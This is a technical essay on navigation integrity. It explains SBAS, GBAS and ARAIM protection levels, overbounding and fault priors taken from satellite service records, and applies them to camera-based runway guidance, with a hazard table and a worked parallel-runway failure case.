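An SBAS moves most of the work to the ground. According to the *Global Positioning System Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) Performance Standard* (2008), the system broadcasts corrections and two kinds of error bound. The user differential range error (UDRE) describes what remains of a satellite's clock and orbit error after correction, and the grid ionospheric vertical error (GIVE) does the same for the delay in the upper atmosphere. The receiver turns these into variances, adds its own for the lower atmosphere and for local noise and reflections, and projects the total through the geometry:

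$$VPL = 5.33\,\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\left(\sigma_{i,\text{UDRE}}^2 + \sigma_{i,\text{iono}}^2 + \sigma_{i,\text{tropo}}^2 + \sigma_{i,\text{air}}^2\right)}$$

The factor 5.33 comes from the Gaussian distribution: a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations, in either direction, once in ten million times. The protection level formula has no term for a faulty satellite. If a satellite fails, the ground system has about six seconds in which it must either broadcast bounds large enough to cover the error or tell receivers to stop using the satellite.

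The safety of the formula therefore depends on the ground monitors. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* describes how WAAS uses one processor to compute the corrections and a separate one to screen the raw data again and calculate the error bounds. One monitor then checks whether the bounds cover the errors in fully corrected ranges, and another checks the position errors at the reference stations. Either monitor can enlarge the bounds or withdraw a satellite. The designers use fault rates to analyse these monitors, but the aircraft never receives those rates.

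Combining errors as a root sum of squares is a compromise. Walter and colleagues considered adding the worst case for each satellite instead, which is safe whatever the error distributions look like. But if ten satellites contributed equally, this would make the protection level more than three times as large, and the system would rarely be available. They also examined errors that aren't Gaussian, such as noise combined with an offset of one standard deviation in either direction. The true one-in-ten-million bound for this error is 6.2 times the standard deviation of the noise. Adding the square of the offset to the variance and using the Gaussian factor gives 7.5 times, which is still a valid bound. But for ten satellites whose offsets all push the height in the same direction, the formula can give a bound that is too low.

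Aviation protection levels are also large because they have to hold for each aircraft. An average over all flights could hide a group of aircraft under a disturbed part of the atmosphere, where errors are much more likely than usual. According to GPS World, most users outside aviation treat everything they don't know as random, which gives them much lower protection levels for the same stated probability. At the WAAS reference sites, vertical protection levels were typically 16 to 28 m, while the largest vertical error observed up to 2008 was under 12 m. The FAA still didn't allow a smaller bound based on those observations, since they might not include the worst conditions.

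The ground network cannot observe signal reflections from the aircraft's structure or faults in its receiver, so only the airborne variance and the receiver's certification cover these. It also cannot protect a receiver that accepts forged corrections. *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact*, published by Inside GNSS, calculates that such an attack could cause position errors of up to 32 km in single-frequency receivers.

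### GBAS and the faulty reference receiver

A GBAS station averages the corrections from several reference receivers, usually four, and the average would be wrong if one of them failed. The aircraft therefore calculates two bounds and uses the larger:

$$VPL_{H0} = K_0\sqrt{\sum_i s_i^2\sigma_i^2}, \qquad VPL_{H1} = \max_j\left(\Big|\sum_i s_i B_{ij}\Big| + K_1\,\sigma_{H1}\right)$$

The first bound has the same form as the SBAS bound and applies when all reference receivers are healthy. The second assumes that receiver $j$ is faulty. The station broadcasts $B_{ij}$, the difference between its correction for satellite $i$ and the correction it would have obtained without receiver $j$. The aircraft calculates how far these differences would shift its height estimate and adds a margin for the noise in the remaining receivers, which has a slightly larger standard deviation, $\sigma_{H1}$.

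ICAO's factors for Category I are about 5.8 for $K_0$ and 2.9 for $K_1$. $K_1$ can be smaller because reference receiver faults are rare, so a higher probability of noise exceeding the bound is acceptable when one occurs. With a $\sigma_V$ of 1.5 m and a $\sigma_{H1}$ of 1.6 m, the first bound is 8.7 m and the noise part of the second is 4.6 m. A faulty receiver would therefore affect the protection level only if it shifted the calculated height by more than about 4 m.

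The ground station supplies the variances for its corrections, and the aircraft supplies those for its receiver. ICAO assumed a fault rate for the reference receivers when it chose $K_1$, and the station's manufacturer has to meet that rate. The two bounds don't cover two receivers failing in the same way. They also don't cover most satellite faults and local disturbances in the upper atmosphere, which the station has to detect with other monitors. Errors in the broadcast orbits need a separate bound.

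### The LPV-200 requirements

The FAA panel designed ARAIM for an approach called LPV-200 (localizer performance with vertical guidance), which brings aircraft down to the Category I decision height of 200 feet without any equipment at the airport. It worked with these vertical requirements:

| Requirement | Value |
|---|---|
| Alert limit | 35 m |
| Time-to-alert | 6 s |
| Probability of misleading information | 10⁻⁷ per approach |
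| Probability of a false alert | 4×10⁻⁶ per 15 s |
| Effective monitor threshold | 15 m |
| Accuracy (95%) | 4 m |

The 10⁻⁷ for vertical errors is half of ICAO's 2×10⁻⁷ integrity risk, and the other half is for horizontal errors. It covers every vertical error that exceeds the protection level for longer than the time-to-alert, including those smaller than 35 m. The false-alert figure is half of ICAO's continuity risk, and the other half covers signal losses and other interruptions.

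The effective monitor threshold comes from operational trials. A height error of more than 15 m can bring an aircraft to its decision height too close to the runway, where the crew may try to land with an unusually steep descent. The monitor must therefore have at least a 50% chance of detecting a fault that causes a 15 m error. ICAO's navigation panel later approved a stricter version, which requires the probability of an undetected fault causing an error above 15 m to be less than 10⁻⁵ per approach. If each of ten satellites has a 10⁻⁵ probability of being faulty, and every such fault could cause an error that large, the monitor may miss only one fault in ten. The FAA panel left this version out of its calculations because it wasn't sure how to interpret it.

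A separate requirement is that, when there is no fault, the probability of an error above 10 m must be below 10⁻⁷. If the error is Gaussian, its standard deviation can be at most 1.9 m, which is slightly stricter than the 2.0 m that the accuracy requirement implies.

### ARAIM and solution separation

In the version that the FAA panel described, ARAIM calculates one position from all satellites and then another for each fault hypothesis, leaving out the satellite that might be faulty. If leaving out satellite $n$ moves the height by more than a threshold $D_n$, the receiver raises an alert. If the height moves by less than $D_n$ and satellite $n$ really is faulty, the position without it is still sound. The error of the full solution then cannot exceed $D_n$ plus the error of that sound position. This gives a bound for each hypothesis:

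$$VPL_0 = K_0\,\sigma_0 + b_0, \qquad VPL_n = D_n + K_n\,\sigma_n + b_n$$

The protection level is the largest of these. Here $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_n$ are the standard deviations of the height with all satellites and without satellite $n$. The terms $b_0$ and $b_n$ allow for small constant offsets in the ranges, for example from the satellites' antennas. ARAIM assumes that these offsets push the height in the same direction, so it adds them directly instead of as squares, which avoids the weakness of the SBAS formula in that case.

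The threshold is $K_{fa}$ times the standard deviation of the difference between the two heights, plus an allowance for offsets. The panel used realistic errors for the threshold, because it is meant to limit false alerts in normal operation, and pessimistic errors for the protection level. In its earlier work, for example, the panel assumed a range offset of 0.10 m for the threshold and up to 0.75 m for the protection level.

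The panel first subtracted 1.3×10⁻⁸, the assumed probability that several satellites fail at once, from the permitted risk, which left 8.7×10⁻⁸. ARAIM doesn't monitor for such failures, so the calculation treats all of them as misleading. In the simplest version, the receiver divides the remaining risk equally among the $N$ single-satellite faults and the fault-free case. A fault with a prior probability of 10⁻⁵ then needs a much smaller multiplier than the fault-free case, because the fault is so rare that the calculation can allow a higher probability of large noise errors when it is present.

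The priors depend on how often faults begin and how long they last. The panel started from 10⁻⁵ faults per satellite per hour and assumed that GPS controllers would flag each one within an hour, which gives a probability of 10⁻⁵ that a satellite is faulty during an approach. The FAA's manual for pilots allows up to two hours for a correction, which would double the prior.

An authority on the ground would send the variances, offsets and priors to the aircraft in an integrity support message, perhaps only once before departure. Wrong values in this message could make every protection level too small. A receiver that only compared solutions that each leave out one satellite would also fail to detect wrong Earth orientation parameters. To detect them, it could compare its GPS position with one from a second system such as Galileo, whose operators determine the Earth's orientation separately.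 But each system would then have to give a good enough position on its own, which would reduce availability.

### A worked example

Suppose ten GPS satellites give a vertical standard deviation of 1.5 m. Leaving out the most important satellite increases this to 2.5 m. With the same error model for both positions, the variance of the difference between them is $2.5^2 - 1.5^2 = 4$, so its standard deviation is 2.0 m. This is also the slope of that satellite in the residual test, in metres of height per unit of residual. Without offsets, and with the FAA panel's risk figures shared equally, the results are these:

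| Calculation | Vertical protection level |
|---|---|
| SBAS: 5.33 × 1.5 m | 8.0 m |
| ARAIM, no fault: 5.77 × 1.5 m | 8.7 m |
| ARAIM, one satellite faulty: 5.07 × 2.0 m + 3.16 × 2.5 m | 18.0 m |
| Residual-based RAIM: 2.0 m × 8.7 + 5.77 × 1.5 m | 26 m |

All of these protection levels are below the 35 m alert limit of LPV-200. If the alert limit were 10 m, the SBAS receiver could continue, but the ARAIM receiver couldn't, because it has to use the 18 m protection level that allows for a faulty satellite. The satellites and the computed position are equally good in both cases. The SBAS protection level is smaller only because the ground system is responsible for detecting the fault.

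More than half of the 18 m protection level comes from the threshold. If the realistic errors were half as large as the pessimistic ones, the threshold would halve, but the protection level would still be 13 m. Range offsets instead increase the protection level. If the absolute values of the $s_i$ without the suspect satellite add up to 4, offsets of 0.75 m add 3 m.

The residual test gives the largest value for two reasons. It combines disagreements in all six degrees of freedom, including many that have little effect on height, while solution separation tests only the height. The RAIM formula also adds the full fault-free noise margin to the largest undetected fault, which is more cautious than necessary.

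### What a new sensor must supply

Calculating protection levels for a new sensor requires an equation that relates the sensor's measurements to position, and evidence that the linear version of that equation is accurate over the whole approach. Bruvik and colleagues have derived a linear version for camera keypoints.

The sensor then needs a bound on the ordinary error of each measurement, with both a standard deviation and a maximum offset, that holds in the worst conditions in which it will operate. The bound must account for any correlation between errors. In a satellite receiver, an error shared equally by all ranges changes the clock correction but not the position. A sensor without a similar unknown to absorb a shared error could pass it directly into the position. The sensor also needs a realistic error model, separate from the pessimistic one, to set the alert threshold.

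The last input is a list of possible faults, with the probability that each is present during an approach. In the example, raising the probability of each single fault from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ increases the ARAIM protection level only from 18 to 21 m. But ten measurements form 45 pairs, and if faults are independent, the probability of two at once rises from about 4.5×10⁻⁹ to 4.5×10⁻⁵, which is 450 times the whole vertical risk budget. The receiver would then have to monitor pairs of faults as well, which requires more redundant measurements.

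If a common cause can shift all the measurements in a mutually consistent way more than once in ten million approaches, none of these formulas can bring the risk within the LPV-200 limit. The sensor would then need to be checked against a source that the same cause does not affect.

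## Error bounds and fault rates drawn from service records

The protection level formulas treat ordinary errors as Gaussian. Because real range errors deviate from a Gaussian distribution, especially in the tails, engineers give the receiver an overbound, a simpler distribution that never understates the probability of large errors. The calculation accounts for faults separately, using their prior probabilities, or fault priors. More than a decade of GPS measurements supports both the overbounds and the fault priors, but the methods used to derive them depend on conditions that keypoint errors may not meet.

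### The overbounding condition

A Gaussian model that bounds each error at the required probability can still fail to bound their sum if it is checked only at that probability. Suppose two independent range errors are each either +5.3 m or −5.3 m, with equal chance. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m has a one-in-ten-million bound of 5.33 m, which neither error ever exceeds. The same model gives a bound of 7.5 m for the sum, but half the time the errors have the same sign and add up to 10.6 m in magnitude.

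Trilles, Maliet and colleagues, in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*, set out the stricter condition that Bruce DeCleene introduced in 2000. If $F(x)$ is the probability that an error is at most $x$ (its cumulative distribution function, or CDF), then $O$ overbounds $X$ when

$$F_O(x) \ge F_X(x)\ \text{ for } x<0, \qquad F_O(x) \le F_X(x)\ \text{ for } x \ge 0$$

The overbound must put at least as much probability beyond any given distance from zero, on each side, as the true distribution does. The 1 m Gaussian fails this test for the ±5.3 m error because it puts only 32% of errors more than 1 m from zero, while all the actual errors are that large.

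DeCleene showed that the condition survives addition if the errors are independent and all the distributions, including the overbounds, are symmetric about zero with a single peak. The proof replaces one error at a time. Let $X$ have density $f$, and add an error that is $+y$ or $-y$ with equal chance. The probability that the sum exceeds some positive value $z$ is

$$\tfrac12\left[P(X>z-y)+P(X>z+y)\right]$$

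As $y$ grows, the first term rises at a rate of $f(z-y)$ and the second falls at a rate of $f(z+y)$. Since $z-y$ is closer to zero than $z+y$, and $f$ is highest at zero, the first term rises at least as fast as the second falls. Moving probability outwards therefore never makes a large sum less likely. Replacing an error with its overbound moves probability outwards, so the sum of the overbounds also overbounds the sum of the errors. With Gaussian overbounds, the receiver needs only one standard deviation per satellite.

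A Gaussian tail falls so fast that it eventually drops below the tail of almost any real error distribution. Trilles and colleagues show that a small part of each distribution can be left unbounded if the total probability of these parts stays below the permitted risk. With ten errors and a permitted risk of 10⁻⁷, the unbounded part of each distribution must have a probability below 10⁻⁸. Confirming this takes so much data that engineers rarely use the result and often assume instead that the Gaussian bounds the entire tail.

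### Bias and asymmetry

Symmetry matters because errors that are biased in the same direction accumulate. Suppose each of ten errors is zero half the time and otherwise the absolute value of a draw from a zero-mean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each error satisfies DeCleene's inequalities for a 1 m Gaussian, but their sum exceeds 3.2 m about two times in three, compared with one time in six under the Gaussian model.

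Rife, Enge and Pervan (2006), in *Paired overbounding for nonideal LAAS and WAAS error distributions*, removed the conditions on shape by placing one bound on each side:

$$F_L(x) \ge F_X(x) \ge F_R(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Usually $L$ and $R$ are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and with means of $-\mu$ and $+\mu$. The true distribution may be lopsided or have several peaks, and only independence is still required. The protection level gains an extra term and becomes $K\sigma_{pos} + \sum_i |s_i|\mu_i$, where $\sigma_{pos}$ is the standard deviation of the position error. The offsets $b_0$ and $b_n$ in the ARAIM equations are terms of this kind.

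Paired Gaussian bounds can be looser than necessary because the right-hand Gaussian must have a heavier right tail than the real errors but a lighter left tail, which may require a large $\mu$. Two-step bounding avoids this by first finding a symmetric, single-peaked distribution on each side, which need not be Gaussian, and then overbounding each of those with a Gaussian.

The designer can accept a larger bias to get a smaller standard deviation. Blanch, Liu and Walter (2021), in *Gaussian Bounding Improvements and an Analysis of the Bias-Sigma Tradeoff*, calculated this tradeoff for six GPS satellites from 12 years of clock and orbit errors sampled every 15 minutes. Each extra unit of bias reduced the standard deviation by only about a quarter of a unit. The smallest possible bias generally gave the lowest protection level, because biases add directly while standard deviations add as squares.

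That record contains at most about 420,000 samples per satellite at each location, so one sample corresponds to a probability of about 2×10⁻⁶. Neighbouring samples are also correlated because orbit errors change slowly. Blanch and colleagues assume that the samples represent the true distribution and do not account for sampling uncertainty, so their calculation does not by itself establish a bound at 10⁻⁷.

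*Wide-Sense CDF Overbounding for GNSS Integrity* (2025) offers a simpler alternative. It keeps DeCleene's inequalities, drops the conditions of symmetry and a single peak, and multiplies the protection level by a factor from a table, which depends on the number of independent errors and the permitted risk.

### What the satellite records support

ARAIM needs a Gaussian bound on each satellite's range error only up to a fault threshold, rather than down to a probability of 10⁻⁷. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) defines a fault as a range error that exceeds a fixed multiple of the satellite's stated accuracy at the worst user location. For GPS the multiple is 4.42, which a Gaussian error exceeds with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The prior fault probability accounts for errors beyond the threshold. The satellite records therefore have to support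 probabilities of about 10⁻⁵, and the receiver's consistency check provides the remaining reduction to 10⁻⁷.

To estimate a fault rate from $k$ faults in an observation time $T$, Walter and colleagues use

$$\hat R = \frac{k + \tfrac12}{T}$$

The added half comes from a Bayesian calculation and keeps the estimated rate above zero when the record shows no faults. GPS had five single-satellite faults in 11 years, and none between 2012 and the paper's publication. Thirty satellites accumulate about 2.9 million satellite-hours in 11 years, which gives 1.9×10⁻⁶ faults per satellite-hour. To allow for changes over time, Walter and colleagues instead use the worst three-year window, which gives 5.7×10⁻⁶. They still recommend 10⁻⁵, the rate the FAA panel assumed, because they do not want to go below the rate promised for GPS.

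The estimate assumes that faults occur independently and at a constant rate. Russia's GLONASS satellites show what happens when they don't:

| | GPS | GLONASS |
|---|---|---|
| Single-satellite faults | 5 in 11 years | 36.6 per year on average |
| Worst three-year estimate, per satellite-hour | 5.7×10⁻⁶ | 4.1×10⁻⁴ |
| Stated limit, per satellite-hour | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ (draft) |
| Faults in several satellites from one cause | none in 11 years | 2 in 9 years, about 10 hours each |

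GLONASS had two single-satellite faults in 2015 and 31 in 2016, so the 2015 record alone would have been badly misleading. Some satellites also failed again soon after recovering. For these reasons, Walter and colleagues declined to validate the draft limit.

For faults that affect several GPS satellites at once, Walter and colleagues recommended a prior of 10⁻⁴, even though none had occurred. Verifying a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour would take about six years without a fault, or 17 years if the estimate allows for one fault that hasn't happened yet. The FAA's *ARAIM Performance Analysis Report* (2021) instead gives 10⁻⁸, in line with what GPS has since committed to. Confirming that figure from service records would take about 5,700 fault-free years, so it depends on trust in how the operator designs and runs the system. A prior of 10⁻⁸ fits within a vertical risk budget of 10⁻⁷ without any monitoring,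 while 10⁻⁴ exceeds it a thousandfold.

The FAA's ARAIM report for the second quarter of 2023 covers 15 and a half years of GPS and three and a half years of the European Galileo system. In *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso used Galileo data from January 2017 to July 2022 and considered those five and a half years only the start of statistical significance. GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026) checks GPS performance from April to June 2026 against ICAO's requirements, but does not check the ARAIM parameters. Three months of data would provide little evidence about them, since 30 satellites would average only 0.7 faults in that time at a rate of 10⁻⁵ faults per satellite-hour.

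### Keypoint errors against the same conditions

Overbounding can work even when errors have heavy tails. *Cauchy-Gaussian Overbound for Heavy-tailed GNSS Measurement Errors* (2026) combines a Gaussian with the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution. For symmetric, single-peaked errors, it reports an average vertical protection level 15% lower than with a single Gaussian. For errors without that shape, the reduction is 21% to 47% compared with two other methods, one of them two-step bounding.

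If the network places a runway corner on the edge of a taxiway, the airport's layout determines the size of the error, and the error distribution gets a second peak. Suppose the network places a corner 40 pixels too far to the right once in 10,000 images. A Gaussian centred on zero then needs a standard deviation of about 11 pixels to cover this peak, even if every other error is below 1 pixel.

Keypoint errors also include biases that averaging over repeated detections does not remove. *Integrity of Visual Navigation* shows an example in which a conventional corner detector visibly misplaces about half the chessboard corners it finds and makes nearly the same errors when run again. For a runway network, the bias could depend on the markings, the slope of the ground or the direction of the sun. If the network places a corner 1 pixel too high at half the runways and 1 pixel too low at the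 others, the pooled errors will look centred on zero, but an aircraft that always lands on the same runway will get the same bias on every approach.

A paired bound can cover this, but $\mu$ has to be the largest bias at any runway and in any lighting for which the system is approved. The bias term also increases the protection level, by about half in the case of eight equally weighted coordinates, noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel and a possible bias of 1 pixel.

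These methods still require independence, which is probably the hardest condition for a camera to meet. All the keypoints in an image pass through the same lens and network. If eight equally weighted errors always move the position in the same direction, their combined effect is 2.8 times what the independent formula predicts. The survey describes 2017 work by Zhu and Taylor that used enlarged covariances and covariance intersection, a way of combining estimates whose correlation is unknown. This protects against misjudging the correlation of ordinary errors, but it doesn't remove the need to know how often glare displaces several corners at once.

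Errors also persist between frames. *Measurement Error Time-Correlation Modeling for Safety-Critical Navigation* describes how to bracket an unknown time correlation in satellite errors between two Gauss-Markov models, in which correlation fades exponentially. This method suits clock and orbit errors, which drift, but it may not suit keypoint errors, because a keypoint can jump from one painted line to another and stay there until the view changes. Because errors persist, a million video frames contain far fewer than a million independent tests of the network.

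A software update can replace the neural network on every aircraft at once. The retrained network may have smaller errors on average but fail at a runway where the old one worked, so the old network's service record cannot simply be applied to it. GPS also changes, but operators replace its satellites a few at a time, and Walter and colleagues use only the years in which its operation was reasonably consistent.

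An FAA circular allows applicants to rely on the service history of a similar system when a failure would be "major" at worst. Walter and colleagues use this provision to justify carrying over a GPS assumption from RAIM to its successor for horizontal guidance. For precision approaches, where misleading guidance is "hazardous", the circular requires a detailed safety analysis. By the same reasoning, similarity to an earlier network would not be enough for camera guidance on a precision approach.

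### Attempts to bound visual errors

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues proposed an error model specifically for integrity monitoring. According to the survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation*, the model predicts the error in a corner's location from the brightness pattern around it, so a corner in shadow gets a different error distribution from one in sunlight. The survey reports good performance on corners like those of a chessboard. This result does not transfer to a neural network, because error models are specific to the detector. A network that processes the whole runway can also fail for reasons that can't be identified from the pixels around one corner.

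Also in 2019, Al Hage and colleagues tracked lane markings from a road vehicle and calculated protection levels with a Student's t-distribution. This distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the protection levels are still unreliable if its scale is wrong. In their tests, combining the camera with satellite positioning sometimes produced a larger error than satellite positioning alone. According to the survey, the likely cause was a mismatch between the assumed and actual camera errors.

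In 2018, Yang and colleagues modelled wrong matches between image features as a separate population of outliers, much as ARAIM separates faults from ordinary errors. But they set the proportion of outliers by hand for each dataset. That proportion serves as a fault prior, and a safety case would have to include evidence that it also holds for new runways and weather. Good results on a test set would not establish a bound at 10⁻⁷ in any of these cases.

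### An example with two kinds of pixel error

Suppose 99.9% of the errors in a pixel coordinate come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, and 0.1% from one with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The overall standard deviation is only 1.05 pixels, so the rare wide errors hardly affect ordinary accuracy figures. A 1-pixel Gaussian predicts an error beyond 5.33 pixels once in ten million samples. The real probability is

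$$0.001 \times P(|N(0,10^2)| > 5.33) \approx 0.001 \times 0.594 \approx 6\times10^{-4}$$

which is about 6,000 times higher.

One remedy is to inflate the Gaussian. The mixture exceeds 38.9 pixels once in ten million samples, so a Gaussian that matches it there needs a standard deviation of 38.9/5.33, or about 7.3 pixels. The mixture still has the heavier tail beyond 38.9 pixels, so this Gaussian is not a full overbound. Satisfying DeCleene's condition at every distance would require a standard deviation of 10 pixels.

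The other remedy is to keep the 1-pixel Gaussian for ordinary errors and declare the 0.1% to be faults. To compare the two, suppose a system averages eight independent measurements of the same quantity, each with this mixture of errors. The permitted integrity risk is 10⁻⁷, and the fault monitor may raise false alerts four times in a million. Following the ARAIM method, it compares the average with averages that leave out each measurement and each pair of measurements. These are the resulting bounds on the average:

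| Treatment of the wide errors | Bound |
|---|---|
| Ignored (1-pixel Gaussian) | 1.9 pixels |
| Exact mixture, no monitor | 5.8 pixels |
| Inflated Gaussian (7.3 pixels) | 13.8 pixels |
| Declared to be faults, with a monitor | 2.5 pixels |

The first bound is unsafe because the true error exceeds it about once in 860 images. The inflated Gaussian is safe, but it is more than twice as large as necessary because it assumes all eight measurements are bad at once. *Principal Gaussian Overbound* reduces this excess for satellite errors by building the bound from a Gaussian mixture. Declaring faults gives a much smaller bound because the monitor detects most of the wide errors that would matter.

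The two remedies also require different evidence. The inflated bound depends on the shape of the tail. If the rare errors had a standard deviation of 100 pixels, the inflated Gaussian would need a standard deviation of 73 pixels instead of 7.3. The bound with faults would stay at 2.5 pixels, because the monitor's calculation does not depend on the size of a faulty measurement's error. It depends on how often faults occur, and a developer can measure a frequency of one in a thousand far more easily than the shape of a tail at one in ten million.

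However, the smaller bound reduces continuity. The monitor would detect a fault in about one image in 220, too often for it to raise an alert each time. It would have to exclude the suspect measurement and continue, and the safety case would have to account for the risk of excluding the wrong one. Four runway corners also provide much less redundancy than eight measurements of one quantity. Excluding two corners leaves four pixel coordinates, which is too few to find a full pose and only one more than needed if the inertial system supplies the orientation.

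The smaller bound is also sensitive to the assumed fault frequency and to the assumption that faults are independent. If each measurement has a 0.1% probability of being faulty, the probability that three or more of the eight are faulty at once is 5.6×10⁻⁸, more than half the permitted risk of 10⁻⁷. At 0.13%, this probability alone exceeds the permitted risk, and the monitor would have to check groups of three as well. If faults share a common cause, they could use up the permitted risk even at 0.1%. At that rate, about 0.8% of images contain at least one faulty measurement. If glare produced three or more faults in just one of every 80,000 of those images, it would use up the entire permitted risk.

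The fault rate at one runway can be much higher than the average over many. An average of 0.1% could come from a network that misplaces each keypoint 10% of the time at one runway in 100 and almost never fails at the other 99. At that one runway, even if faults were independent, three or more of the eight measurements would be wrong in about 4% of images. A fault prior for keypoints would therefore have to hold for each runway and each kind of lighting, much as the GPS fault definition uses the worst user location.

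## How vision guidance can fail: evidence from hazard analysis

A fault prior is of little use unless it is clear which faults it covers. Safety engineers specify these in a threat model, which lists how large each fault is, how suddenly it begins, how long it lasts and how probable it is. They can then test a monitor against every fault on the list. If a fault is missing, the risk calculation in effect assigns it zero probability.

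Satellite threat models show how specific the entries have to be. A clock jump affects one satellite and begins instantly. A jump of 10 nanoseconds makes that satellite's range wrong by 3 m until the controllers flag it, which the FAA panel assumed would take no more than an hour. Wrong orbit data may affect one satellite or, like the wrong Earth orientation parameters described earlier, all of them at once. An ionospheric gradient is a change from place to place in how much the upper atmosphere delays the signal, and its entry must specify the gradient's steepness, width and speed. If the delay changes by 300 mm per kilometre, a GBAS correction that is right at the airport is wrong by 3 m for an aircraft 10 km away.

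### Faults along the processing chain

*Integrity of Visual Navigation* divides camera positioning into four stages: recording pixel intensities, locating features in the image, associating them with points on the map, and solving for the pose. A fault can begin at any stage. The table includes four hazards that the survey does not discuss: displaced thresholds, repainted markings, outdated survey data and deliberate spoofing. A system that relies on published runway coordinates is exposed to all four. The table's entries on whether the keypoints still fit a runway mostly follow from camera geometry, not from records of real failures.

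| Fault | Keypoints affected | Do they still fit the runway's shape? | Duration | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure or glare | One to all | Sometimes | Seconds or longer | Check of image brightness |
| Motion blur | All | Often | A few frames | Blur detector |
| Partial occlusion | Usually one or two | Rarely | Until the view clears | Residual test, high predicted uncertainty |
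| Image unlike the training data | One to all | Unpredictable | Up to the whole approach | Detector for unfamiliar images, second position source |
| Parallel runway | All | Yes, if the dimensions match | Up to the whole approach | Second position source, painted runway number |
| Parallel taxiway | All | Partly, as it is usually narrower | Up to the whole approach | Residual test, second position source |
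| Displaced threshold | Two | Nearly, at long range | Every approach to that runway | Residual test at short range, independent distance |
| Repainted markings | Two to all | Sometimes | Until someone updates the data | Notices to pilots, inspection |
| Outdated survey data | One to all | Yes, if all are wrong by the same amount | Until someone corrects the data | Comparison with satellite positions |
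| Lens calibration bias | All | Partly | Every flight by that aircraft | Residuals averaged over many flights |
| Camera misalignment | All | Partly | Every flight by that aircraft | Comparison with inertial orientation |
| Solver finds a wrong pose | None | Nearly, in some cases | One frame or longer | Repeating the solution from other starting guesses |
| Deliberate spoofing | The attacker's choice | Yes, if the attacker plans it | The attacker's choice | Second position source, inspection |

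The survey's motion-blur example shows how a fault can shift every keypoint at once. The blur creates a second set of corners, each displaced from the real one by a similar amount. If the system uses the second set, its position estimate is wrong, but the residuals may not reveal the error.

A displaced threshold lies beyond the start of the pavement, and aircraft may not land before it. Suppose the database gives the corners at the threshold, but the network marks the start of the pavement, 300 m earlier. The camera simulated by Bruvik and colleagues has a 25 mm lens and 3.4-micrometre pixels. From 5 km before the pavement, the far end of a runway 50 m wide, 3 km beyond the threshold, would appear 44 pixels wide. A solver that also estimates orientation would predict about 46 pixels, but one pixel of noise in each coordinate can hide the difference. The computed distance to the threshold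 would be roughly 300 m too short, and on a 3-degree path that error alone would put the aircraft 16 m too low.

Camera misalignment can also be hard to see in the residuals. A mounting angle error of 0.05 degrees moves every keypoint sideways by about 6 pixels. If the inertial system supplies the orientation, the best-fitting position at 5 km from the runway is about 5 m to one side and leaves mismatches of less than 2 pixels at the corners. Bad timing can cause a similar error. If the image is 0.1 seconds older than the inertial data and the aircraft is turning at 3 degrees per second, the orientation is wrong by 0.3 degrees.

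Outdated survey data can be harmless. The camera measures the aircraft's position relative to the real runway, so if the published coordinates of all four runway corners are off by the same 5 m and the approach path uses the same coordinates, the errors in the position estimate and the path cancel. They no longer cancel if the system switches to satellite guidance during the approach.

Association faults need a different model, because they can occur even when every pixel location is correct. With four runway corners, there are 24 ways to match image points to map points. Because a rectangle is symmetric, four of these fit perfectly. One is correct, one puts the aircraft on approach to the opposite end of the runway, and two put it underground. The residual test can't rule out the three wrong matches, but a compass and an altimeter can.

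A count of past incidents would not give a useful prior probability that someone will paint or project a false runway, because that depends on the person's intentions. It is also hard to assign a probability to images unlike the training data, because nobody can list them all in advance. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, warn that a network may give highly confident but severely wrong predictions for such images. A small predicted uncertainty therefore does not rule out a large error.

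### Consistent and inconsistent faults

As with satellite ranges, a residual test on keypoints misses any fault that looks like a change of position. It can detect wrong keypoints only if no single aircraft pose fits all the keypoints to the known runway. In an example from Valentin and colleagues, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position could explain both the two wrong corners and the two correct ones, so the test flagged the image. When the researchers introduced a similar 184 m error into every prediction for their validation set of 1,261 images, the residuals were clearly larger than for the unaltered predictions.

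This is good evidence that the test can catch a large error in the runway's apparent length, but weak evidence that it would catch the network choosing the wrong runway, because the researchers cropped each image around the labelled runway before passing it to the network. They also point out that the test works less well as the pixel errors become more correlated, and can't detect a fault when they are perfectly correlated.

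The guarantee is even weaker with four corners. When the orientation is unknown, Bruvik and colleagues can monitor faults in only one corner at a time, because the other three are needed to determine the pose. The 184 m example shows that the test can catch some two-corner faults, but the protection level doesn't cover the worst of them. One of their example faults is a misidentified runway edge, which would normally move the corners at both ends of that edge. Under their assumption of independent faults, at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per keypoint, the probability that both corners are wrong is 10⁻⁸. But a network can misplace both corners through the single error of mistaking a painted line for the edge, and nothing suggests that this error would be as rare as 10⁻⁸.

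More keypoints help against inconsistent faults, as long as most of them are right. The survey gives an example in which 60% of the measurements share the same large bias. A method that rejects the minority would throw out the good measurements and make the position estimate worse.

### The parallel-runway case

Suppose an aircraft is approaching the left-hand of two parallel runways, which are the same size and 300 m apart with aligned thresholds, and the network detects both. The pipeline in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* selects the candidate with the highest confidence score and passes all its keypoints to the solver. If the right-hand runway scores 0.94 and the left-hand one 0.91, the solver receives four accurately located corners of the wrong runway, together with the map coordinates of the left-hand one.

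Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the displacement from the left runway to the right one, $\mathbf{p}$ the true camera position and $\mathbf{R}$ its orientation. A camera's view depends only on where objects are relative to it, so

$$\mathrm{proj}(\boldsymbol{\xi}_k + \mathbf{d} \mid \mathbf{p}, \mathbf{R}) = \mathrm{proj}(\boldsymbol{\xi}_k \mid \mathbf{p} - \mathbf{d}, \mathbf{R})$$

for every corner $k$. The solver therefore finds a position 300 m to the left of the true one, and it fits as well as the correct position would have fitted the correct runway. The only residual comes from ordinary noise. This equation is exact, so a more accurate treatment of the camera's nonlinearity would make no difference.

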